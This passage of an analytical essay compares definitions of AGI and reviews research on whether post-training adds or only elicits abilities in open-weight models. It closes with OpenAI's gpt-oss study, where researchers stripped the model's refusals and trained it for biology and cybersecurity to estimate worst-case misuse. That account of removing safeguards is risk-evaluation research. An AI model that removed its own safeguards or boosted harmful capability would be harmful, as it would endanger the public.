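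His organisation, ARC Prize, applies this to AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It says an AGI could acquire any skill a human can, and just as efficiently. Joscha Bach, another researcher in the field, similarly thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet first, according to Musser's article.

### One model under three definitions

An invented example shows how far apart these definitions can be. Imagine an open-weight model with the following profile:

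- Working alone, it outperforms people at tasks that account for 55% of all wages.
- It gets full marks for nine of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, and zero for storing new memories.
- It needs 50 practice rounds to learn an unfamiliar game that people learn in 10.

Suppose someone downloads the model and adds a memory system that earns it full marks for the missing ability but doesn't make it learn games any faster.

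| Definition | As published | With the added memory |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, counting by wages | AGI | AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90%, not AGI | 100%, AGI |
| ARC Prize | Not AGI, five times too slow | Not AGI, five times too slow |

The modifier has turned an open model into AGI only under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. Under the charter's definition, the developer had already published AGI. Under ARC Prize's definition, the modifier is still far from AGI. The model and the modification are the same in every row, but each definition sets a different *T* in the earlier condition *S* < *T* ≤ *S* + *G*.

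Even the middle row is debatable. The simplest memory system is a file in which the model takes notes. Hendrycks and colleagues might well refuse to count the notes as memory, since they designed their tests to look for underlying abilities because systems can often compensate for a missing one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would probably count them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that scratchpads have worked far better than he would have expected. Whether notes count matters a great deal for open models, because writing a note-taking scaffold is much easier than giving a model a new kind of memory.

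### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

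Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised many more of these chips in the same post. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

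Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test. Huang had used one in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would take before an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI in this sense already existed, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value forever. Few researchers accept this definition, because a successful company may not need anything close to the full range of human skills (Fortune, 2026). Nobody has shown that a model meets it. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, says this remains hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent by itself, builds such a business.

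Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by corporate fiat. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial reason to declare AGI. Huang clearly did, since belief that AI is advancing fast helps sell chips. He could still be right, but his financial interest is a good reason to prefer a test that someone else chose.

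In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the AGI Society, which publishes research on general intelligence, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted. Astra's scores were uneven: 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society found no direct evaluation of Astra on several of the proposed tests.

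The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

### Two scores on the same games

Astra's most interesting result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, then win, and scores higher for using fewer actions. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

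The two set-ups differ mostly in memory. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries only the notes it writes down from one move to the next. The other set-up uses a feature of OpenAI's service that preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the service condenses it, which is called compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports this effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. The official software had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, with only brief notes of its earlier thinking.

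The two headline scores for Astra also come from different effort settings, but this explains very little of the gap.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did about as well at low effort as at maximum when its reasoning was preserved. Without that memory, extra effort helped a lot but never made up for the loss.

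OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score, while ARC Prize reports both. ARC Prize likes the standard set-up because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to win that way. The higher score is more relevant to misuse, because a bad actor would use whichever set-up worked best. Someone running an open-weight model can also preserve its reasoning without a feature from the developer.

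ARC Prize does not consider even the 99.9% result to be proof of AGI. The games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite end, unlike most of life. Still, Astra's performance is hard to explain by practice on familiar problems. With preserved reasoning at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

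### Marcus's ten tasks and the bond market

In his reply to Huang, Marcus pointed to ten tasks from a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage agree in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that an AI able to do eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000.

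Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might manage: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing an accurate obituary, and learning a new video game within hours. Two require expertise: writing a sound legal brief and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, making a Nobel-quality discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is good evidence on the last task, though the bet requires success on twenty papers from different fields.

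Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. The arithmetic supports this, because an AI that could do everything on the ordinary and expert lists would complete only six tasks and fail the bet, as would nearly every well-educated adult. But Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence for generality, not that a system with six can't be general, so failing the bet wouldn't prove that AGI is absent.

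Under a rule that bears directly on open models, the bet's judges may accept some tailoring for each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. For all ten tasks, that would be about $10 million and two person-years, which a company could easily afford. Marcus and Brundage are therefore testing what a system can do after reasonable modification, while most other definitions don't make clear whether modification is allowed.

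Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs of AGI in interest rates. He argues that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centres, but he told Roytburg that the rise is far smaller than explosive growth would imply. His test measures what investors expect AI to do to the economy. A model could match people at every mental task and barely move interest rates for a while if it cost too much to run or companies were slow to adopt it.

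Others think AGI already exists, including Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models qualified because they could do many things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but not very good. By that standard, the first useful open-weight language model was already an AGI, so a bad actor would not have to turn it into one. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject such claims, arguing that people who make them confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which they see as the original point of the term.

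### Is the word any use?

Some researchers attribute the many competing answers to the question itself. Aguilera Briones compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People who understand these words well still disagree about them, because applying them also involves a value judgement. He claims only that AGI partly fits this description, but he expects the argument to continue even with better evidence about what models can do.

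He illustrates this with the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on psychological tests or learning efficiency. He couldn't settle it for economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. He is right, though, that the choice of definition determines when AGI counts as having arrived. Under the old Microsoft contract, that choice could have had large financial consequences.

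Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more mathematical complaint. He argues that "this system is AGI" isn't even false until the speaker has fixed four things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up (*μ*), a way of scoring performance (Π) and a budget of time, computing and other resources (*B*). The generality of a system *A* is then its average score on tasks *τ* drawn according to *μ*:

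*G*_*μ*(*A*; *B*) = average of Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*).

Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of short programming tasks and 20% of tasks that take months. If 90% of the tasks in a test are short, its average success rate is 87.5%. If 90% are long, its average is 27.5%. Someone who sets the threshold for AGI at 80% will call the same model AGI in the first case but not in the second.

Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. But if someone swaps out 1% of the tasks, an average like the one above can fall by at most one percentage point, so only a system that was already near the bar would drop below it. Small changes to every task, such as rewording them all, could lower the average more. He also proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is AGI. Tests for AGI can still be useful, just as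 software tests are useful even though no procedure can find every bug in every program.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, consider AGI a misleading goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that humans aren't general at all, since evolution shaped them for a small set of tasks and they can't see which abilities they lack. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, who has no chance against an ordinary chess program. They would rather aim for systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at any important task, including useful tasks people can't do.

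Hassabis and Elon Musk have answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these. They are probably right about brains, but this makes little difference to the worry about open models, because a system that could do everything people can do would be just as dangerous in the wrong hands even if people called it specialised.

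Hanna and Bender go furthest and call AGI a myth. In their view, the term has no precise meaning, its definitions suit the people who offer them, and talk of it helps technology companies attract money and avoid accountability. The $100 billion clause and Huang's post both fit that description, though a technology can become powerful even while people exaggerate it for money. Their account of the technology itself has held up less well. In June 2025, they described chatbots as programs that are proficient at one thing, predicting words. These models do learn by predicting words, but one that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and beats most people at it is proficient at more than that.

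A good reply to all of these objections is that a vague goal can be clear from a distance and become unclear as you get closer. Someone travelling from Edinburgh to London knows which way to go and can tell that Newcastle isn't London. It becomes unclear whether they have arrived only when they reach the outer suburbs, and then they need an address. In 2015, nobody needed an exact definition of AGI to see that AI was far from it. Now that models pass some of the tests and fail others, the term is much less useful, and it is better to ask which abilities a particular system lacks.

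### What a modifier would have to add

Definitions of AGI differ in whether they require a system to work on its own, act physically, keep learning after release or affect the economy. If an open model lacks a feature that a definition requires, a bad actor would have to add it.

| Definition | Autonomy | Physical skill | Learning after release | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes | Unclear, since much paid work is physical | Not stated, but many jobs need it | No, only the ability to do the work |
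| Microsoft contract | No | No | No | Yes, $100 billion in profit |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | No, on a separate scale | No | Yes, new skills | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not directly, though they test planning | No | Yes, 10% of the score | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, the agent acts alone | No | Yes, within each environment | No |
| ARC Prize | Yes, in its latest test | In principle, but its games need none | Yes, at human speed | No |
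| Legg's minimal AGI | Some, as an agent | No | Yes, as people typically do | No |
| Hassabis | As far as human thinking needs it | No | Yes | No |
| Marcus and Brundage | For some tasks | No, they left it out on purpose | Some, such as new games | No |
| Fridman's question to Huang | Yes | No | Not stated | Yes, a $1 billion company |

A scaffold can supply part of the autonomy, but it can't guarantee that the model stays on task. When Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

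Physical skill would require a robot and a model that can control it, which puts it beyond most individuals. Economic effect requires customers, so a terrorist working in secret could never build AGI under the Microsoft definition, no matter how capable the system was. This suggests that the definition is the wrong one for thinking about misuse.

Learning after release is the most common requirement in the table. Someone who modifies an open model has an advantage here over someone who rents a closed one, because they can keep training the weights whenever they like. But that may not give the model anything like a person's ability to learn on the job.

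The September declarations also change what a bad actor would have to achieve. If Astra is AGI, as Brockman believes, the bad actor only has to bring an open model up to Astra's level, and the best open models are some months behind it. If AGI means learning any skill as efficiently as a person does, the bad actor may have to solve a problem that the frontier laboratories are still working on.

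## Does further training add abilities or bring out ones already there?

Turning an open model into AGI, under any definition, requires training that adds the abilities the model lacks. Many researchers think post-training rarely does this, because pretraining creates nearly all of a model's abilities and post-training only brings them out. If they are right, the original pretraining limits the gain *G* that a modifier can achieve.

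In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert compares a pretrained model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team builds before the season, and post-training to the aerodynamic and other adjustments it makes during the year. The best teams improve more through those adjustments than from one year's car to the next. His own group raised one model's average test score from 35 to 48 by redoing the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. Even if pretraining sets a ceiling on a model's abilities, post-training can still produce large gains below it. Lambert also says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and researchers have debated this for much of the past two years.

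### What counts as a new ability

A language model gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so even a poor model can, strictly speaking, already write any proof that fits in its output. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours in that set more reliable, and creates one when it adds new behaviours to the set.

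Some behaviours appear on nearly every attempt, and others are rare but turn up with enough sampling. Making a rare behaviour common is elicitation, however impressive the result looks. Other behaviours need a long run of unlikely steps, so the complete behaviour almost never appears even though each step is possible. Still others are out of reach because the model lacks the necessary information. Li and Liu think reaching these takes search, tools, feedback on intermediate steps, or new data, as well as a reward.

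The mathematics of reinforcement learning helps explain why. Developers often penalise the model for drifting far from where it started. With that penalty, the best possible result of training is

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*.

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability of an answer *y* before training, *q*(*y*) is its probability afterwards, *R*(*y*) is its reward, *β* is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount that depends on its reward. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and *β* is 0.1. The odds of a right answer then rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the model used to get the answer right 1% of the time, it now does so 99.6% of the time. If it used to succeed once in a trillion attempts, it now succeeds about once in 45 million, a difference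 nobody would notice. Some developers drop the penalty, but the model still can't learn from a right answer it never produces during training.

To find out what was already within reach, researchers mostly use **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If training raises the success rate to 90%, someone who tests the model once before training and once after will probably think it has gained a new ability, even though 100 tries would probably have produced a right answer before the training.

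Pass@k can overstate a model's ability, because with enough attempts a model can guess a short numerical answer by luck. It can also understate ability if the model gets too few attempts, since a problem that it solves once in 1,000 tries on average has a 90% chance of going unsolved in 100. And a right answer among 100 attempts is only useful to someone who can pick it out, which is easy for a program that can be tested and much harder for a business plan.

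### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the starting model?

In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model seemed to show that reinforcement learning creates reasoning. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, rewarding it mainly for correct answers, which were checked automatically. R1-Zero learned to write long solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Many people concluded that models could keep teaching themselves new ways to reason.

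Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested that conclusion by comparing models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. In the main comparisons, each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model that had only been pretrained, on 2,000 competition-level problems and tested it during training.

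| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became much more reliable, but the range of problems it could ever solve shrank a little. On a set of 30 competition problems, a similarly trained model solved 19, while the original solved the same 19 plus four more. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also point to several studies that found R1-Zero's habit of checking its own work in models before any reinforcement learning.

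This is good evidence for a ceiling, but the same table shows that a model can start far below it. The original model solved 10% of new problems on the first try and 69% within 256 tries. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and in the main comparison all of them left first-try performance more than 40 points below that 69%. Someone who only brought out a model's existing abilities could still make it several times more useful.

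Nvidia researchers replied in 2025 that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and had looked mostly at mathematics, where the starting models already had plenty of practice. They trained ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They also periodically reset the reference point for the drift penalty so the model could move further from where it started.

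*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with ProRL, tested ProRL harder by giving it and its starting model between about 1,000 and 16,000 attempts at each question. With 2,048 tries, both models solved every question on a hard graph-colouring puzzle, so ProRL's much higher score on the first try (96%, against 12% for the starting model) may not reflect a new ability. Across all the tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

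Judging by the 48, reinforcement learning seems to go beyond the starting model sometimes, though rarely. I would give the 175 less weight when assessing misuse, because an answer that takes thousands of attempts to find was barely usable to begin with.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps, but improved again when the number of attempts per problem was raised from 16 to 512. The extra attempts may have helped by raising pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, 16 attempts include a success only 1.6% of the time, compared with 40% for 512 attempts. Some apparent ceilings are therefore limits on how much computing someone will pay for.

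Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that both sides are partly right. Early in training, the model mostly repeats good answers it has already found, which makes the alternatives less likely. Once those answers are near their maximum probability, a better but rarer one can become more likely if the model happens to sample it. They derive this for the choice of a single token, so it is a plausible account of long training but doesn't prove that long training will work.

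### Ways past the ceiling

A small experiment shows where reinforcement learning stops making progress. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end (12345 becomes 23451), and the other adds three to the first digit (12345 becomes 42345). The models were tested on performing two to four operations in a row, using both kinds, and earned a reward only if they got everything right. The table gives first-try success before and after reinforcement learning.

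| What the model had learned beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Qwen could do each operation perfectly but learned nothing from practising them together, because it never succeeded. A hundred examples were enough for it to start learning. Gemma learned without those examples because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Qu concludes that it is impossible to tell whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without first checking what the starting model can do.

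The same method works on real mathematics. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each model 256 times per problem to find problems it could barely solve and problems just out of its reach. They fine-tuned the model on 20 worked solutions from a teacher, ten for each kind of problem, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems that five small models could solve within 256 tries had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

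Distillation can also raise the ceiling on what a model can do. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its starting model no matter how many attempts both were given. But the new ceiling is mostly set by what the teacher model can do. Someone modifying an open model could use distillation to help it catch up with a closed one. Distillation would help much less with an ability that no existing model has, because a person would have to write the examples and might not know how.

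Agents may be a more important exception, because they can get new information while they work. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts per question, with up to five rounds of searching in each, the starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. A version fine-tuned on expert examples of the same training problems solved 73.

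Four extra questions aren't many, and some of them may already have been within the starting model's reach. If it could solve a question once in 100 tries, it would still fail all 64 attempts about half the time. The comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing, because the reinforcement learning version solved nine questions that the fine-tuned version missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned version solved.

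Fine-tuning did better in mathematics. When Wu and colleagues used each method to train the same model on the same dataset, fine-tuning kept or widened the range of problems it could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. The most likely explanation is the quality of the examples. Li and Liu point out that fine-tuning trains a model to imitate whatever examples it is given, and Zhai and colleagues had built their search examples from the dataset's annotations. Such examples may not teach a model much about how to search.

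In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. From the same position, the trained agent chose a better next step than the original in only 47% of cases in a programming task and 43% in a simple navigation game. But after a mistake, it chose better about two-thirds of the time. When both agents continued a programming task from the same mistake, the trained one finished 38.5% of the time and the original 22.9%.

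Recovering from mistakes matters a great deal on long tasks. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in five, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the task, it will finish a ten-step task 11% of the time. If it learns to repair half of its mistakes, it will finish 35% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to turn an open model into an autonomous worker, which OpenAI's definition of AGI requires. The advantage shrank or disappeared when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few steps.

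*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the starting models' limits as "largely unbreached", although it includes methods meant to overcome them. The experiments also used small models. The largest in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion parameters, and most of the others had fewer than 10 billion, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A larger model can probably solve more problems before further training, so reinforcement learning would have more successes to build on. This would raise the limit set by the starting model, but it doesn't show that training can take a model past that limit.

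### Reasoning is easier to bring out than missing knowledge

The clearest case of training bringing out existing abilities is s1, a 2025 model from Muennighoff and colleagues that got much better at mathematics after training on about a thousand worked examples. A thousand examples are too few to teach that much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge and learned mainly to use it in longer reasoning.

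LIMA, an earlier project that used a similarly small set of examples, concluded more broadly that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches them which style to use. Lambert thinks this goes too far. He agrees that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, but he thinks a model that learns to reason through a problem before answering has changed in more than style. He also accepts that very large fine-tuning sets can teach new skills, but considers this much less efficient than bringing out existing ones.

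Facts are different, because a model can't learn the name of a street it has never read about through practice. O'Brien and colleagues based a safety measure on this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text about certain dangerous subjects from the pretraining data, then tested how much fine-tuning it took to restore the knowledge. It took far more than undoing safeguards added after pretraining, because the fine-tuning had to teach the subject instead of just getting the model to discuss it. However, someone who already has the missing information can still fine-tune the model on it or put it in the prompt.

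Some abilities required for AGI are more like facts a model never learned than reasoning skills it has but doesn't show. Storing new memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero, may be one of them. If a model has no way to store new memories, post-training can't bring that ability out.

### Measuring improvements in computing power

An older approach measures the size of an improvement, regardless of where the ability comes from. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the **compute-equivalent gain**, which is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 40% on a test, and a search tool raises that to 55%. If a model without the tool would need 10^25 operations to score 55%, the tool's compute-equivalent gain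 is 10.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on improving models with tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and training on better data. Most of these methods improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that many more people can improve a model than can pretrain one. It recommends that developers leave a "safety buffer" for later improvements by applying restrictions before a model becomes dangerous.

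A fivefold compute-equivalent gain on one test means that the model does as well on that test as one trained with five times the compute. The larger model would still be better at almost everything else. A calculator, for example, would have an enormous compute-equivalent gain on long multiplication but none on translation.

Developers now spend so much on reinforcement learning that pretraining compute is a less natural unit than it was in 2023, but no single number has clearly replaced it. Evaluators often measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete, and researchers who study post-training compare whole pass@k curves. Zhai and colleagues limit the number of rounds of tool use as well as the number of attempts, because no number of one-search attempts can replace a search that depends on the result of an earlier one.

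None of these measures shows a developer what outsiders will discover after a release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a developer can hire a team to push its model as far as possible, but probably can't find a substitute for "the entirety of the ML research community". The paper suggests forecasting improvements and monitoring them as they appear.

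### Does training on one skill help or harm the others?

Most definitions of AGI require broad ability, so a large gain in one skill is not enough. Someone modifying a model would need that gain to spread to other skills, or would have to train many skills without damaging the rest.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training, on about 100 sets of questions. Average scores can hide losses, because a model that forgets one answer and learns another gets the same total. So they counted the questions that each model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and the reverse. They also corrected for guessing, because on yes-or-no questions a model that guessed every time would appear to forget a quarter of the answers between two tests.

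Forgetting was usually milder than earlier research had suggested. Models trained to reason straight after pretraining made large gains in mathematics and logic, and most of their losses were in general knowledge and culture. The s1 models and others trained on similarly small datasets forgot little but also gained little outside mathematics. Among models trained on larger datasets, those given a broad mixture mostly had low to moderate losses and moderate gains, while some trained narrowly on programming lost a good deal and gained little elsewhere.

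Some of that loss was probably superficial. A few programming models answered multiple-choice questions with a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues note that a model may still have knowledge it no longer shows, just as an apparent gain may come from better elicitation of what the model already knew. Bigger models generally forgot less. Merging a trained model with its original didn't reliably help.

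Training a model on one skill seems to improve mainly closely related skills. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on mathematics can raise scores on other reasoning tests, such as logic puzzles. But when Zhai and colleagues trained their model to search, it solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after, solving three new ones and failing three it had previously solved. Someone who wanted to improve a model broadly would probably have to train it on a broad range of tasks, as Moonshot did across hundreds of domains for K3.1 Pro.

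Forgetting is the easier problem to avoid. Someone modifying a model can keep the original weights, train a separate small correction for each kind of work, and have a scaffold choose which one to load. The resulting system could cover many tasks, which might be enough to meet a definition of AGI based on paid work. But it would need new training for each unfamiliar kind of task, so it would do badly under definitions based on how fast a system learns.

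## What happened when people tried to push open models as far as they could?

Most experiments on whether training adds abilities used small models and modest budgets, so they don't show how far someone with money and skill could take a large one. A few organisations have tried to find out. Before releasing its open model, OpenAI made a more dangerous version of it to see how bad the result would be. Other companies have retrained Chinese open models to compete with closed ones. These results are the closest anyone has come to measuring *G*, the gain a modifier can afford.

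### OpenAI's attempt on gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually tested how often a model refused harmful requests, but that is a poor guide to what happens after someone retrains it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead acted as an attacker might and trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know how much the training would add and how the resulting model would compare with models people could already get.

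The team assumed an attacker with technical skill, good software for reinforcement learning, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That describes a company or a small state better than an individual. The team left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold and that a little more training wouldn't change that.

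They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which barely affected its general abilities. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it in biology, with a web browser and specialised data, and in cybersecurity, with a command line and puzzles from hacking competitions. They mainly compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

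The biology scores below are percentages from PaperNotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an unofficial summary that puts the study's charts into tables. "Before" is gpt-oss with its refusals removed. The last column is the share of the gap to o3 that the browser and the training closed, calculated as (after − before) / (o3 − before).

| Biology test | Before | After | Best other open model | o3 | Gap closed |
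|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 88% |
| Gryphon Free Response | 62.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 95% |
| ProtocolQA | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 34% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 24% |

The sources differ slightly on the first row. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss finished one point ahead of o3, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts it 1.2 points behind, as in the table. Either way, the two scored about the same. On the last two tests, the browser and the training closed much less of the gap. The median human expert scored 42% on ProtocolQA, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so both models were also below that.

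Most of the improvement came from giving the model a browser, which raised the four scores by about 4 points on average. Training it on specialised biology data added about 2 more.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On the three for which PaperNotes gives both models' scores, the retrained gpt-oss averaged 50.1% and o3 averaged 50.4%. On the fourth, Virology Troubleshooting, gpt-oss's score fell from 42.2% to 36.4% after it got the browser and the extra training. The study's main finding, that gpt-oss stayed below o3, therefore holds for OpenAI's own tests taken together, but the two models were roughly equal on the three outside tests with scores for both.

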